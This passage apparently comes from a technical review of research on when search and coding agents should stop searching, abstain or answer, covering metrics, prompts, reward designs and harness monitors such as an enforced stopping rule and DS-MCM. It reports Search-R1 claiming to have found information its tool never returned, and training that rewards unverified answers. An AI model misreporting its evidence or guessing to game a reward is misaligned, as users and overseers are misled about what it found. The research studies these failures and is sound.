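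Suppose an agent generates 400 tokens per question, reads 2,000 and searches twice, which TPC counts as 1,900 tokens. If the agent gets six out of ten questions right, its TPC is about 3,170. Suppose a third search adds 750 tokens to the count for each question and raises the score to seven out of ten. TPC rises to about 3,790, which Xie and colleagues would treat as a sign of over-search. But a user might happily accept 7,500 more tokens across the ten questions for one more right answer. TPC also treats a wrong answer the same as an unnecessary "I don't know", so it can't replace a decision rule that accounts for the harm of errors.

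Average TPC was 382 without search and 765 with it. The metric is most informative when accuracy stays about the same. When Xie and colleagues replaced Wikipedia with a noisy collection of web pages, the models searched much more and TPC rose to 3.6 times its earlier level. Accuracy on answerable questions fell by about one point, and abstention hardly changed.

They also calculated the fewest searches that would have produced each correct response. Models used 70.5% more than this minimum, but the absolute difference was small, with an average of 0.62 searches where 0.36 would have been enough. Results on questions this easy are weak evidence of how much models over-search in runs with dozens of searches.

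### Prompts that encourage abstention

Xie and colleagues tried four remedies with six models:

| Remedy | Answerable: correct | Unanswerable: abstained | TPC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.4% | 50.2% | 733 |
| Prompt that allows abstention | 69.9% | 60.2% | 555 |
| Examples of abstention in the prompt | 69.6% | 63.4% | 584 |
| Step to judge whether the question is answerable | 69.9% | 61.5% | 664 |
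| Added documents saying there is no answer | 70.9% | 53.8% | 736 |

The three changes to the prompt or workflow raised abstention by 10 to 13 points and lowered accuracy by less than two points. This is worthwhile if unanswerable questions are common. They may be much rarer in ordinary use than in this test set, which would make the loss on answerable questions matter more. Even with the best remedy, the models attempted over a third of the unanswerable questions. Adding documents helped little, perhaps because the search tool ranked them too low to reach the models.

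A language model judged whether each response was an abstention. It agreed with a human annotator on 84 of 100 responses, so small differences between the remedies may not be real.

### Ending a run without an answer

An agent should also be able to stop when a question has an answer but its search tool can't find it. *BAPO* (2026) notes that search agents trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outcomes, almost never say "I don't know".

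In *To Answer or to Abstain*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) attribute this to the reward. Training usually gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, so guessing can only help. Adding a small reward $r$ for abstaining makes abstention the better choice when the chance of being right is below $r$. But when they trained a 7-billion-parameter model this way from scratch, a reward of 0.05 led it to abstain 99.9% of the time and get nothing right. Early in training, the model is probably wrong so often that abstaining earns more on average than answering, and once it stops trying to answer, it can't learn to search.

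Zhang and colleagues instead set the reward separately for each training question:

$$r=1-p^{\gamma}$$

Here $p$ is how often an earlier version of the model answered the question correctly, and $\gamma$ controls how strongly training favours trying to answer. With their preferred $\gamma$ of 0.2, abstaining is the better choice when $p$ is below about 25%. They also adjust the reward during training if the model abstains more or less often than expected.

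For a model first trained on example searches, this lowered accuracy across all questions from 55.2% to 52.9% but raised the share of its answers that were right from 55.9% to 66.2%. If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one −1, the average score per question rises from 0.12 to 0.25.

Developers who can't retrain a model can change what the search tool returns. A search tool normally returns its closest matches even when none of them is relevant. In *Search Engines Never Say No*, Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran (2026) took a copy of Wikipedia and removed the articles needed to answer 557 questions. They compared ordinary search with two changes. One was a system prompt instruction to answer "unknown" when there was no supporting evidence. The other was a tool that replaced its results with a message that nothing reliable had been found and the information might be missing. The table shows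 how often agents abstained, averaged over two question sets.

| Agent | Ordinary search | System prompt | Tool message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 14% | 19% | 94% |
| Qwen3-32B | 31% | 42% | 100% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 28% | 36% | 57% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 2% | 14% | 3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1% | 21% | 4% |
| Search-R1 | 0% | Not tested | 1% |

The message worked very well for the Qwen models, but it raised Qwen3-8B's average on HotpotQA from 1.4 searches to 4.1. When the message also suggested trying another query or answering "unknown", the average fell to 1.7 and the model still abstained on nearly every question. A warning above the usual results had little effect. Search-R1 searched more after the message and then usually answered anyway, often claiming to have found information that the tool never returned.

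Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 often answered from memory, and with ordinary search they got about 37% of these questions right. The system prompt reduced their wrong answers by about 5 points but also reduced their right answers by nearly 10. On these figures, the prompt is worth using only if a wrong answer does almost twice as much harm as a right one does good.

The tool message also depended on knowing which questions had lost their articles, which a real tool would have to infer. Chandradevan and colleagues built a simple detector and set it to wrongly refuse no more than 5% of answerable questions. It caught only 16% of the unanswerable questions in one set and 37% in the other, and Qwen3-8B's abstention rate rose to only about 26%.

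People working under a time limit often finish without an answer. Lee and colleagues gave native Korean speakers 30 minutes for each of 60 questions. They got 9 right and 7 wrong, and ran out of time on 44. On the same questions, GPT-5.5 got 26 right and 24 wrong, and gave no answer to 10. If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one −1, the people and the model both score 2. With a larger penalty for wrong answers, the people score higher.

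Agents that are good at completing tasks aren't necessarily good at recognizing when to stop. In *AgentAbstain*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks involving many kinds of tools. One task in each pair was feasible, and the other had a single change that should have made the agent decline or ask for clarification. On average, the models handled 80.6% of the feasible tasks correctly, but only 59.1% of the others. Success on one task in a pair was almost no help in predicting success on the other. When the problem appeared only during the run, 74% of the failures came after a tool result had already shown it to the agent.

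## Whether the agent can be left to decide for itself

An agent may continue after a tool result reveals a problem because it misread the result, in which case better models might not need an outside monitor. Or it may lack some other information, such as how many steps it has left, which a sentence in the prompt could supply. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) tested both explanations by giving agents a search tool designed to fail. Most of the agents recognized that the results were useless but kept searching, and no change to the prompt reliably stopped them.

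### A search tool that fails on purpose

The questions came from HotpotQA. Each had its own collection of ten paragraphs, two of which contained the facts needed to answer it. The agents used the original ReAct actions and could take up to eight per question, counting the answer as one. When the tool failed, the harness returned a paragraph from another question's collection, which was almost always useless.

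Every question came in six versions that differed in when the tool failed. It never failed, always failed, failed for the first one, two or three results and then recovered, or worked for two results and failed from the third onward. An agent that gives up at the first bad result does poorly if the tool later recovers, as does one that never gives up if the tool keeps failing. Success rates below are averages over all six versions unless stated otherwise.

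The experiment recorded three things separately:

- Judgment: after each result, the harness copied the conversation and asked the copy whether the last result was useful or useless. The agent never saw this exchange, so it could not affect the run.
- Belief: on another copy, the agent estimated its chance of success if it kept searching and if it answered immediately.
- Action: the agent searched again or answered.

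### Comparing runs at the same step

An agent that stops because of its evidence should be more likely to answer the longer its current run of useless results. But when a tool fails from the start, that run grows with every step, so an agent that simply answers at a fixed step can look as if it is responding to the results. Zhang and colleagues therefore compare runs that have reached the same step:

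$$\Delta=P(\text{answer}\mid\text{all results judged useless})-P(\text{answer}\mid\text{latest useless, an earlier one useful})$$

Suppose runs A and B have each received five results. The agent judged all five useless in run A, but judged only the second result useful in run B. Both runs have used the same number of steps and have just received a useless result, but run A has had five useless results in a row, compared with three in run B. A positive $\Delta$ means that agents answer more often in situations like run A. It is zero for an agent that decides by the number of steps alone or waits for a deadline, and negative for one that answers more readily when it has useful evidence from earlier.

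Tests on simulated agents showed why this comparison is necessary. One agent always answered at its sixth action, and its $\Delta$ was zero. A simpler measure, which compared how often agents answered after four or five failures with how often they answered after one or two, gave it a score of 0.50, as if it had responded strongly to the evidence.

Success rates can't replace $\Delta$ either. An agent that keeps going until its deadline may have the same success rate as one that stops after enough useless results. But if the budget grows, only the first will use every extra step.

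A negative $\Delta$ isn't necessarily a fault, since an agent with useful evidence may have good reason to answer. Zhang and colleagues therefore fitted a statistical model that separates the effect of earlier useful evidence from the effect of the run of useless results. For the three smallest models, each further useless result lowered the chance that the agent would stop and answer by only 1 to 2 percentage points.

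### Agents that judge correctly and keep searching

All the models whose judgments the experiment recorded called 97–100% of the failing tool's results useless. When a paragraph with needed facts first appeared, four of five models called it useful 77–98% of the time, so they weren't simply calling everything useless. The fifth, Qwen2.5-7B, called such paragraphs useful 57% of the time.

These judgments rarely led the agents to stop. The table counts questions on which the tool always failed and the agent judged five results in a row useless.

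| Agent | Questions with five useless judgments in a row | Questions it then answered |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 122 | 3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 282 | 1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 292 | 1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 284 | 1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 284 | 19 |
| Search-R1 | 165 | 29 |

Five of the seven agents in the experiment therefore answered at most 7% of such questions. Search-R1 answered 18%. The rate for Claude Sonnet 5 can't be calculated because the necessary judgments were not saved.

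Answering would often have been better than continuing to search. When the harness forced Claude Haiku 4.5 to answer after five useless results, it got 114 of the 284 questions right. The three smallest models succeeded 15–17% of the time when they answered at that point, and at most 7% when they continued.

No single error in estimating their chances of success explains why the agents kept searching. Qwen3-8B overestimated its chances if it continued. Llama-3.1-8B underestimated its chances if it answered immediately, while Qwen2.5-7B overestimated its own. The agents also usually kept searching at points where their estimates favoured answering. Llama-3.1-8B answered at only 32 of 595 such points, and Qwen2.5-7B at 267 of 2,443.

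### Telling the agent more

The basic prompt mentioned neither the limit of eight actions nor that an unanswered question would count as wrong. An agent could reasonably keep searching under those instructions, so Zhang and colleagues tried five additions:

- Permission: the agent may answer from its own knowledge.
- Budget: permission, plus the limit, a countdown, and a warning that no answer counts as wrong.
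- Stated rule: permission, plus an instruction to stop searching and answer after five useless results in a row.
- Call cost: the budget prompt, plus a price of 0.05 points per search or lookup, with 1 point for a right answer.
- Running count: after each result, the harness shows the agent its own judgment and how many useless results it has had in a row, then asks it to weigh continuing against answering.

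The table gives $\Delta$ for each prompt. The last row is for a rule that the harness enforces.

| Condition | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic prompt | −0.11 | −0.02 | −0.06 | −0.07 |
| Permission | −0.16 | −0.19 | −0.32 | +0.01 |
| Budget | −0.18 | −0.10 | −0.20 | 0.00 |
| Stated rule | −0.31 | +0.09 | −0.18 | +0.08 |
| Call cost | −0.18 | −0.17 | −0.19 | +0.09 |
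| Running count | −0.24 | −0.14 | −0.15 | Not tested |
| Enforced rule | +0.33 | +0.37 | +0.33 | +0.33 |

Permission barely changed the behaviour of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. It made Qwen3-8B answer earlier, but often too early. When the tool was going to recover after three failures, Qwen3-8B answered 55% of questions before it had seen any real results.

The budget prompt got the three smallest models to answer, but mostly on the final action allowed. With a tool that always failed, 51–79% of their answers came then. When the limit doubled to 16 actions, the median answer moved from the eighth action to the sixteenth. Qwen3-8B's average number of tool calls rose from 5.8 to 12.0, while its accuracy on these questions went from 20% to 18%.

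Stating the rule partly worked for Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-32B, but the other two open models answered early regardless of what they had judged. Adding a price per call changed little for the smaller models, which still waited for the deadline.

Claude Haiku 4.5 responded much more to the price. With a price, it answered nearly every question on which the tool always failed, but the evidence did not affect when it answered. Its success rate averaged 66.3%, compared with 61.1% under the enforced rule on the same 200 questions. Part of this gap may come from fixes for badly formatted replies, which the runs with a price had and the earlier runs lacked. Formatting errors and cut-off replies affected 4–5% of the earlier runs.

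The running count of useless results tested whether agents judge each result correctly but lose track of the total. The three smallest models saw the count but did not stop searching in response to it. Qwen2.5-7B's success rate rose to 36.0%, the largest gain from any prompt, but it did so because the model answered early regardless of the evidence.

Agents might also keep using a bad tool because their only alternative is to give up on finding evidence. Zhang and colleagues added a second search tool that always worked and told the agents to use it when the first was not useful. When the first tool failed throughout, Qwen3-32B had switched by its fourth action on 95% of questions, Qwen3-8B on 73%, and Llama-3.1-8B on only 17%. Llama-3.1-8B answered 5% of these questions correctly, compared with 50% when the first tool worked.

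### A rule that the harness enforces

Since prompts didn't reliably connect the judgments to a decision, Zhang and colleagues moved the decision into the harness. Their rule works as follows:

1. After each result, ask a copy of the conversation whether the result was useful or useless.
2. Add one to a counter if the reply is "useless". Reset the counter to zero after any other reply.
3. When the counter reaches five, disable searching for the next turn and tell the agent to answer.

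This rule is similar to Wald's test but simpler, using a count instead of a sum of likelihood ratios. The positive $\Delta$ in the last row above follows from the design, because the rule acts on the same judgments used to calculate $\Delta$. Separate results were therefore needed to show that the rule improves success and that the stopping point doesn't depend on the budget.

| Condition | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B |
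|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic prompt | 19.2% | 26.3% | 44.8% | 50.9% |
| Stated rule | 20.6% | 26.7% | 43.9% | 52.6% |
| Budget | 32.8% | 31.2% | 46.4% | 58.1% |
| Enforced rule | 23.7% | 32.8% | 47.4% | 57.2% |
| Budget and enforced rule | 37.5% | 33.7% | 47.8% | 57.8% |

The enforced rule raised success for all four open models and for Claude Haiku 4.5, which went from 50.1% to 59.8%. When Haiku's tool always failed, the rule raised the model's success from 0% to 38%. Under the rule, doubling the budget hardly changed how soon agents answered.

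But the budget prompt alone did about as well as the rule for three of the open models and much better for Qwen2.5-7B, whose main fault was answering too soon. If steps are free and the deadline is known, waiting until the last step to answer doesn't reduce accuracy. The rule is more useful when searches cost money or the step limit is high. Combining the two was the safest choice, since the budget prompt prevents many early answers and the rule prevents long, useless runs.

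The advantage of enforcing the rule over stating it in the prompt is less certain for Qwen3-8B. This model often copied a placeholder from its instructions instead of giving an answer, which counted as wrong. When Zhang and colleagues asked it again for a real answer in those cases, the advantage shrank from 3.4 points to 0.3. The advantage remained for the other three models.

The rule could also have helped just by making agents answer at some point. To test this, the harness replaced the agent's judgments with random ones, keeping the share of "useless" judgments the same. The real judgments did better, but only by 1.1 to 2.9 points. For Qwen2.5-7B, random judgments produced 3.4 points of the 4.5-point gain over the basic prompt, so most of its improvement came from being made to answer eventually.

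A crude program also worked well as the judge, with about the same average success as the agent's own judgments. It called a result useless when fewer than a quarter of the question's content words appeared in the result's first 400 characters. It probably worked because unrelated paragraphs are easy to spot. When the tool instead returned on-topic paragraphs that didn't contain the answer, the program did 5 to 8 points worse than the agents' judgments.

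Asking a copy of the agent after every result takes three to five extra model calls per question. Many of these calls are avoidable, because agents often write that a result didn't help before they search again. A program that looked for such statements in the agent's reasoning kept success within one point of the original rule for three of the four open models. It rarely worked for Qwen2.5-7B, whose written thoughts were mostly empty.

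### Exceptions and limits

Claude Sonnet 5 was the only agent that, without help, partly based its stopping on the evidence. Its $\Delta$ was +0.12, estimated from when the tool had actually failed because the agent's judgments were not saved. Sonnet still used its whole budget on 29 of the 65 questions where the enforced rule would have stopped it. With a permanently failing tool, the rule raised Sonnet's success from 40% to 51%. The average gain over all six versions was only 2.2 points on 100 questions, which could be due to chance.

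More reasoning did not produce the same behaviour. When the tool failed permanently, Qwen3-32B answered 97% of questions in its reasoning mode and 11% without it. But the reasoning mode was no better at telling when to wait. When the tool was going to recover after two failures, the model in this mode answered 47% of questions before getting any real result.

The main pattern held on 300 new questions and on claims from the FEVER fact-checking dataset. It also held, though less strongly, when the failed results were on topic. In that test, the four open models called 84–97% of the failed results useless and answered 2–23% of questions after judging five results useless.

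The threshold of five suits an experiment in which tools recover after at most three failures. When the tool recovered after five failures, the rule cut Qwen3-8B's success from 41.0% to 19.7% and Qwen3-32B's from 42.7% to 29.0%. The threshold would probably be much too low for the long searches that Liu and Zhu studied, where at least 77.5% of each agent's search episodes added no new evidence. At that rate, if episodes were independent, any given five in a row would have a 28% chance of adding no new evidence.

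The gains from forcing an answer after repeated failures also depend on what the model has memorized, because if a tool never returns anything useful, a right answer has to come from memory or a guess. Many models can answer HotpotQA questions from memory. On BrowseComp-Plus, agents are rarely right without a gold document, so forcing an answer would gain very little. There, a harness could use the same count of failures to make the agent change its queries or say that it couldn't find the answer.

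All the failures were simulated and most of the models were small, but coding agents with larger models show a similar gap. *Knowing When to Stop* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) introduces ImpasseBench, in which agents try to repair software but meet obstacles such as a source folder they have no permission to edit. Among runs that needed outside help, 98.6% collected enough evidence to show that they needed it, yet 33.5% still used their entire 80-step budget. On average, agents had this evidence after about 7.5 steps and then made about 39 more tool calls. GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra never ran out of steps on these tasks, while Kimi K2.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 often did. Giving agents a tool for asking a person for help, with instructions on when to use it, cut the share of runs that used every step from 34.0% to 6.7% in matched runs. A few agents then asked for help too early, when a retry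 would have fixed the problem. A denied edit can prove that continuing is pointless, which a failed search cannot do, so these agents had more reason to stop than search agents do.

### Training on final answers alone

If stopping is a skill, training might teach it and make an outside rule unnecessary. The best evidence for this comes from Databricks AI Research's *KARL* (2026), which trained the open model GLM 4.5 Air to search document collections. The reward depended only on the final answer, not on the number of searches. For questions like those in BrowseComp-Plus, the reward was 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else. For biomedical reports, it was the share of required facts that the report contained.

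The model made eight attempts at each training question, and the researchers dropped questions on which all or none succeeded. Training then compared each attempt's reward $r$ with a baseline for the same question, calculated from all $G$ attempts:

$$\hat V=\beta\ln\left(\frac1G\sum_{i=1}^{G}e^{r_i/\beta}\right)$$

The new model $\pi$ learns to make each attempt $y$ more or less likely than the old model $\pi_{\text{old}}$ did, aiming for:

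$$\beta\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y)}=r-\hat V$$

The parameter $\beta$ limits how far the new model moves from the old one, though the actual system uses two such parameters. With $\beta=1$ and three right attempts out of eight, the baseline is about 0.50. Training aims to make each right attempt about 65% more likely and each wrong one about 39% less likely. This adjustment applies to everything the model wrote in an attempt, including its decision to stop, so the model can learn when to stop without a separate reward for that decision.

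After training, accuracy on 230 BrowseComp-Plus questions rose from 44.7% to 58.5%. On 87 questions where the original model and both trained versions always found every labelled document, accuracy rose from 53% to 71%. In the wrong runs on those questions, the trained model made an average of 57 searches after the last needed document had arrived, down from 134 for the original. That is still a lot of wasted searching, but the drop came without any instruction to search less.

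In one example, a question had five constraints. The original model tried to verify all of them and reached its 200-step limit. The trained model answered without confirming the last one, after 57 steps in one attempt and 7 in another. *KARL* describes this as learning to commit to an answer when further searches yield less and less evidence. Such answers are still not fully verified, and the reward encourages them because it doesn't penalize wrong answers.

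The trained model could also keep searching. On another question, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave up after 25 steps and the original model ran out of steps, but the trained model found the right answer at step 155.

Training also introduced a new fault. On a question that required arithmetic with sports statistics, the trained model stopped after 13 queries without giving an answer, although it had already retrieved the numbers it needed. It had been searching for a page that stated the result instead of calculating it. Across the test questions, the agent gave up early in a larger share of runs after training. *KARL* suggests that the model may have learned a false link between short runs and right answers. This is plausible because wrong runs tend to be longer, so a model that copies the length of successful runs could quit when a question needs more work.

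### Rewarding the right number of searches

Rewarding only the final answer doesn't always shorten searches. In *SAAS*, Tang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained small Qwen models this way, and by step 50 of training the models searched on almost every question. The share of searches made after the agent already had enough evidence rose to about half.

The difference from *KARL* may come from the starting points. GLM 4.5 Air often ran out of its 200 steps without answering, so learning to finish earned it more reward. The Qwen models had easier questions and could make at most five searches. An extra search could raise their score but not lower it.

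A fixed penalty for every search made things worse, as the model avoided searches it needed and its training collapsed at around step 250. A fixed penalty also doesn't adjust to what the model has learned. The share of questions it could answer without searching rose from 12.7% at step 100 to 24.3% at step 300.

SAAS therefore estimates how much searching each question needs as training proceeds. The current model makes eight attempts, four with search and four without, which sort the questions into three groups:

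- If at least two attempts without search are right, the question needs no search, and every search costs 0.05.
- If no attempt without search is right but at least one with search is, the question needs search. The fewest searches in any right attempt becomes the minimum, $N_{\min}$, and each search beyond it costs 0.05.
- Otherwise, the evidence is unclear and searches cost nothing.

The total reward for an attempt is:

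$$R=F_1+\mathbb{1}[F_1=1]\,R_{\text{search}}$$

$F_1$ measures the word overlap between the model's answer and the stored answer, and $R_{\text{search}}$ is the penalty from the list above. The penalty applies only to fully correct answers, so the model can't raise its reward for a wrong answer by searching less. A fully correct answer after four searches earns 0.80 if the question needed none and 0.90 if it needed two.

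The model first trains with the answer reward alone, and the penalty starts only when accuracy stops improving. The smallest model's average accuracy fell from 45.8% to 40.9% when Tang and colleagues applied the penalty from the beginning, and to 42.8% when they grouped the questions only once, before training.

The next table compares SAAS with training on answers alone, averaged over seven question sets.

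| Model | Accuracy, answers alone → SAAS | Searches per question |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 46.5% → 45.8% | 2.26 → 1.13 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 50.2% → 48.7% | 2.94 → 0.97 |
| Qwen3-4B | 53.6% → 52.8% | 2.21 → 1.25 |

On average, searches fell by 43% to 67% while accuracy fell by only 0.7 to 1.5 points. Accuracy fell more on some questions that need several facts. For Qwen2.5-7B, it dropped from 57.6% to 53.6% on HotpotQA and from 49.2% to 45.9% on 2WikiMultihopQA.

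Whether this is worthwhile depends on the penalties for searching and for wrong answers. On HotpotQA, the 7-billion-parameter model saved about two searches per question and lost 4 points of accuracy. If a right answer is worth 1 and a wrong one −1, the saving outweighs the loss when the penalty per search is more than about 0.04. The earlier worked example used a penalty of 0.05 per check, which would barely justify the loss in accuracy.

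The reward can also discourage verification. Suppose one attempt on the novelist question finds B and answers without looking up any siblings, while another first confirms that B has a composer sister. Both answers are correct, but the first attempt sets the minimum number of searches, so the second loses 0.05 for its extra check. SAAS can therefore teach an agent to skip a check that would have caught a wrong answer on another question.

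### Training on the choice the agent did not make

Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *To Search or Not to Search*, train the boundary between searching and answering more directly. Their method, called DAS, goes back through a finished run and tries the other choice:

1. At a point where the agent searched, it instructs the agent to answer with what it already has. If that answer is right, the search was unnecessary.
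2. If the run ended in a wrong answer, it instructs the agent to keep searching from that point.
3. It pairs each original run with the better alternative. An immediate right answer beats a run with an unnecessary search, and a run that continues to a better result beats one that stopped too soon.
4. It trains the model to prefer the better run in each pair.

The last step uses direct preference optimization, a standard method for training on pairs. For the history $x$ before the decision, the preferred continuation $y_c$ and the rejected one $y_r$, it minimizes the average of:

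$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_c\mid x)\,\pi_{\text{old}}(y_r\mid x)}{\pi(y_r\mid x)\,\pi_{\text{old}}(y_c\mid x)}\right)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the new model raises the odds of the preferred continuation relative to the old model. Unlike a penalty on searches, these pairs can push the model toward either answering sooner or searching longer.

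DAS improved both accuracy and efficiency in experiments on Natural Questions, HotpotQA and 2WikiMultihopQA, which are relatively short tasks. On HotpotQA, most of the benefit of searching came within three rounds, so the results provide little evidence about runs with dozens of searches.

The labels are also imperfect. DAS treats a right answer as proof that the agent knew enough, but the agent may have guessed. It treats a wrong answer as proof that the agent needed more evidence, but in a run with a utilization gap, the agent may have needed to reason better about what it had already found. A training pair that favours more searching would then teach it the wrong behaviour.

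### What trained agents respond to

The three training experiments measured accuracy and either the number of searches or how long runs took. An agent could improve on both measures by learning a good typical run length, without learning to respond to its evidence. *KARL*'s attempts of 7 and 57 steps on the same question are evidence against a fixed length, but they are only one example. Running the trained agents with a failing tool and comparing them at the same step would show more about whether they respond to their evidence.

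Search-R1, the only search-trained agent in the failing-tool experiment, gives some reason to doubt that an agent can be left to decide for itself. It had been trained with a reward for right answers, on questions that included HotpotQA. When the tool always failed, it answered from memory after one or two searches on 27% of questions and used its whole budget on 45%. At the same step, it was no more likely to answer after a longer run of failures. It also judged results poorly, calling 89% of real ones useless. The enforced rule still raised its average success by 2.4 points. Search-R1 did not have the extra training that SAAS or DAS provides, so this result doesn't show that they would fail the same test.

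These methods also require access to the model's weights and questions with known answers. Developers who use a closed model usually have neither the weights nor the answers to their users' questions. They can change the prompt or the harness, but in the failing-tool experiment, only changing the harness made when to stop depend on the evidence for every tested model.

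## Monitors that compare the agent's confidence with its evidence

A harness that counts useless results can detect when a search tool has stopped helping, but not when an agent draws too firm a conclusion from results that look useful. In January 2026, Sun and colleagues proposed DS-MCM (Deep Search with Meta-Cognitive Monitoring), a monitor for the second problem. At each step, it measures how widely the search results spread over different topics and how uncertain the agent's reasoning is. A mismatch between the two triggers a closer look.

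The design borrows the idea of metacognition, the monitoring of one's own thinking, from cognitive neuroscience. Sun and colleagues describe two levels of it in people. A fast process notices conflicts and surprises as they occur. A slow process reflects on what went wrong and draws on experience, but runs only when the fast one triggers it. *MOLDCAST* (Banerjee and Usbeck, 2026) cites evidence that the brain registers a conflict with what a person knows within about 400 milliseconds. The analogy explains why DS-MCM has two parts, but only tests on agents can show whether they work.

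### Searching entropy

The fast monitor starts with the five documents that a search returns. An embedding model turns each one into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar content get similar lists, and the monitor groups similar documents into clusters. If $p_i$ is the share of the documents in cluster $i$, the searching entropy at step $t$ is:

$$SE_t=-\sum_i p_i\log p_i$$

With natural logarithms and equal weight for each document, this is 0 when all five documents fall in one cluster and 1.61 when each is in its own cluster.

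The measure adapts an earlier one called semantic entropy, which applies to a model's answers. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) gives the example of asking a model four times for the capital of Canada. If it answers Toronto twice, Montreal once and Vancouver once, the answers form three clusters with an entropy of 1.04, which suggests that the model is guessing. That method puts two answers in the same cluster only if each implies the other.

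DS-MCM clusters by similarity instead, and similar texts can contradict each other. Banerjee and Usbeck give the example of two sentences, one putting a town's 2010 population at 1,200 and the other at 1,400, whose embeddings are close because only one number differs. Two pages that list different professions for novelist A's sibling, composer and engineer, would probably share a cluster. A list of prizewinners and a history of A's home port would probably fall in different clusters, although they don't conflict. Searching entropy therefore measures variety of subject matter better than it measures disagreement.

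Searching entropy also covers only the latest search. If a page from step 3 contradicts a page from step 9, the searching entropy at step 9 doesn't reflect the contradiction.

### Reasoning entropy

The second measure comes from the model's own probabilities. Before a language model writes each token (a word or part of a word), it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The monitor takes the $K$ most likely tokens at each of the $N$ positions in the agent's reasoning, rescales their probabilities $q_{jk}$ to add up to 1, and averages the entropy:

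$$RE_t=\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N}\left(-\sum_{k=1}^{K}q_{jk}\log q_{jk}\right)$$

A low value means the model strongly favoured one token at most positions. But the average can hide the uncertainty that matters most. Suppose a thought has 200 tokens, and 198 of them have an entropy of 0.20 each. At the other two, the model gives two names equal probability, so the entropy is 0.69. Those two tokens raise the average only from 0.200 to 0.205.

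Reasoning entropy is a poor guide to correctness on its own. *AlphaDiana* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) recorded it for two models on mathematics and science questions. Entropy often fell after a tool returned a result, in both correct and incorrect runs. Some long, incorrect runs had low entropy throughout.

High entropy is ambiguous too, because an agent with unclear evidence ought to be uncertain. *AgentNoiseBench* (2026) compared 50 runs with and without unreliable tools. Entropy fell during the normal runs, but with unreliable tools it stayed high from the middle of the run onward. This supports DS-MCM's premise that a monitor should judge the agent's uncertainty against the quality of its evidence.

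### Flagging a mismatch

To learn what uncertainty is normal, DS-MCM fits a straight line to steps from past successful runs:

$$\widehat{RE}_t=a\cdot SE_t+b,\qquad a\ge 0$$

The residual is the difference between actual and expected reasoning entropy, $\epsilon_t=RE_t-\widehat{RE}_t$. The monitor flags a step if $|\epsilon_t|>2\sigma$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the residuals in successful runs.

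Here is an invented example with $a=0.30$, $b=0.25$ and $\sigma=0.10$, so the monitor flags residuals above 0.20 or below $-0.20$. In the first two rows, all five documents are about novelist A's family and name the engineer as A's only sibling. In the last two rows, a search for ship's doctors returns two documents about A, two about B and one about a third novelist.

| Evidence | Reasoning | SE | Expected RE | Actual RE | Residual | Flag |
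|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | Confident | 0 | 0.25 | 0.20 | −0.05 | No |
| Clear | Wavering | 0 | 0.25 | 0.60 | +0.35 | Yes |
| Divided | Confident | 1.05 | 0.57 | 0.20 | −0.37 | Yes |
| Divided | Wavering | 1.05 | 0.57 | 0.60 | +0.03 | No |

A simple limit on reasoning entropy would treat equally confident steps alike, whether or not the evidence justified that level of confidence. DS-MCM flags an agent that settles on answer A when the search results also support B, or that is still undecided about A after five pages have ruled it out.

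Many flags will be false alarms. If residuals follow a bell curve, about 5% of the steps in successful runs lie beyond two standard deviations. If steps are also independent, a successful run of 30 steps has about a three in four chance of at least one flag. The slow monitor therefore must be able to dismiss a flag.

The line also makes overconfidence hard to catch when the results look coherent. Entropy can't fall below zero, so with clear evidence the residual in this example can't go below −0.25, and only near-total certainty triggers a flag. If $b$ were below $2\sigma$, even complete certainty wouldn't trigger one.

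### Experience memory and the slow monitor

The slow monitor uses a memory of past steps. To build it, Sun and colleagues split 500 runs on BrowseComp questions into steps and labeled each step a success or failure according to the outcome of its run. They then had GPT-5.2 write a short lesson for each step. They instructed it to describe what the agent did well if the step was labeled a success, and to diagnose the fault and suggest an improvement if it was labeled a failure.

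When the fast monitor flags a step, the slow monitor does the following:

1. It computes an embedding of the current step, which includes the question, the reasoning, the action and the tool's reply.
2. It retrieves the two most similar successes and the two most similar failures, each with its lesson.
3. It gives these and the current step to a critic model, Qwen3-30B, which decides whether the agent has made an error.
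4. If so, the critic writes a correction, and the harness adds it to the agent's context before the next step. If not, the agent carries on undisturbed.

An optional version also adds new steps to the memory during use. It has no correct answers to label these steps with, so it relies on the two monitors' verdicts and could store the monitors' mistakes as lessons.

### Conclude, continue or verify

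DS-MCM doesn't attach a fixed action to a flag. But Sun and colleagues describe what each kind of mismatch may indicate, and their diagnoses suggest different choices about stopping:

| State of the run | Their diagnosis | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Confident reasoning, ambiguous evidence | Premature commitment or ignored counter-evidence | Verify the candidate, or continue and look for rivals |
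| Uncertain reasoning, clear evidence | Misused information, the wrong tool or unstable reasoning | Reread the results, then conclude if they settle the question |
| Uncertain reasoning, ambiguous evidence | Normal exploration of several hypotheses | Continue |

The lessons from failed runs also cover stopping. They include gathering too little information, closing the question too early and failing to verify.

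The correction is only advice, so the agent can still answer. The fast monitor also has no list of constraints, so it can miss that consistent evidence is incomplete. In the early stop on novelist A, the evidence is clear and the reasoning is confident, as in the first row of the worked example, so the monitor does not intervene even though the agent never looked up any siblings.

### Results on four benchmarks

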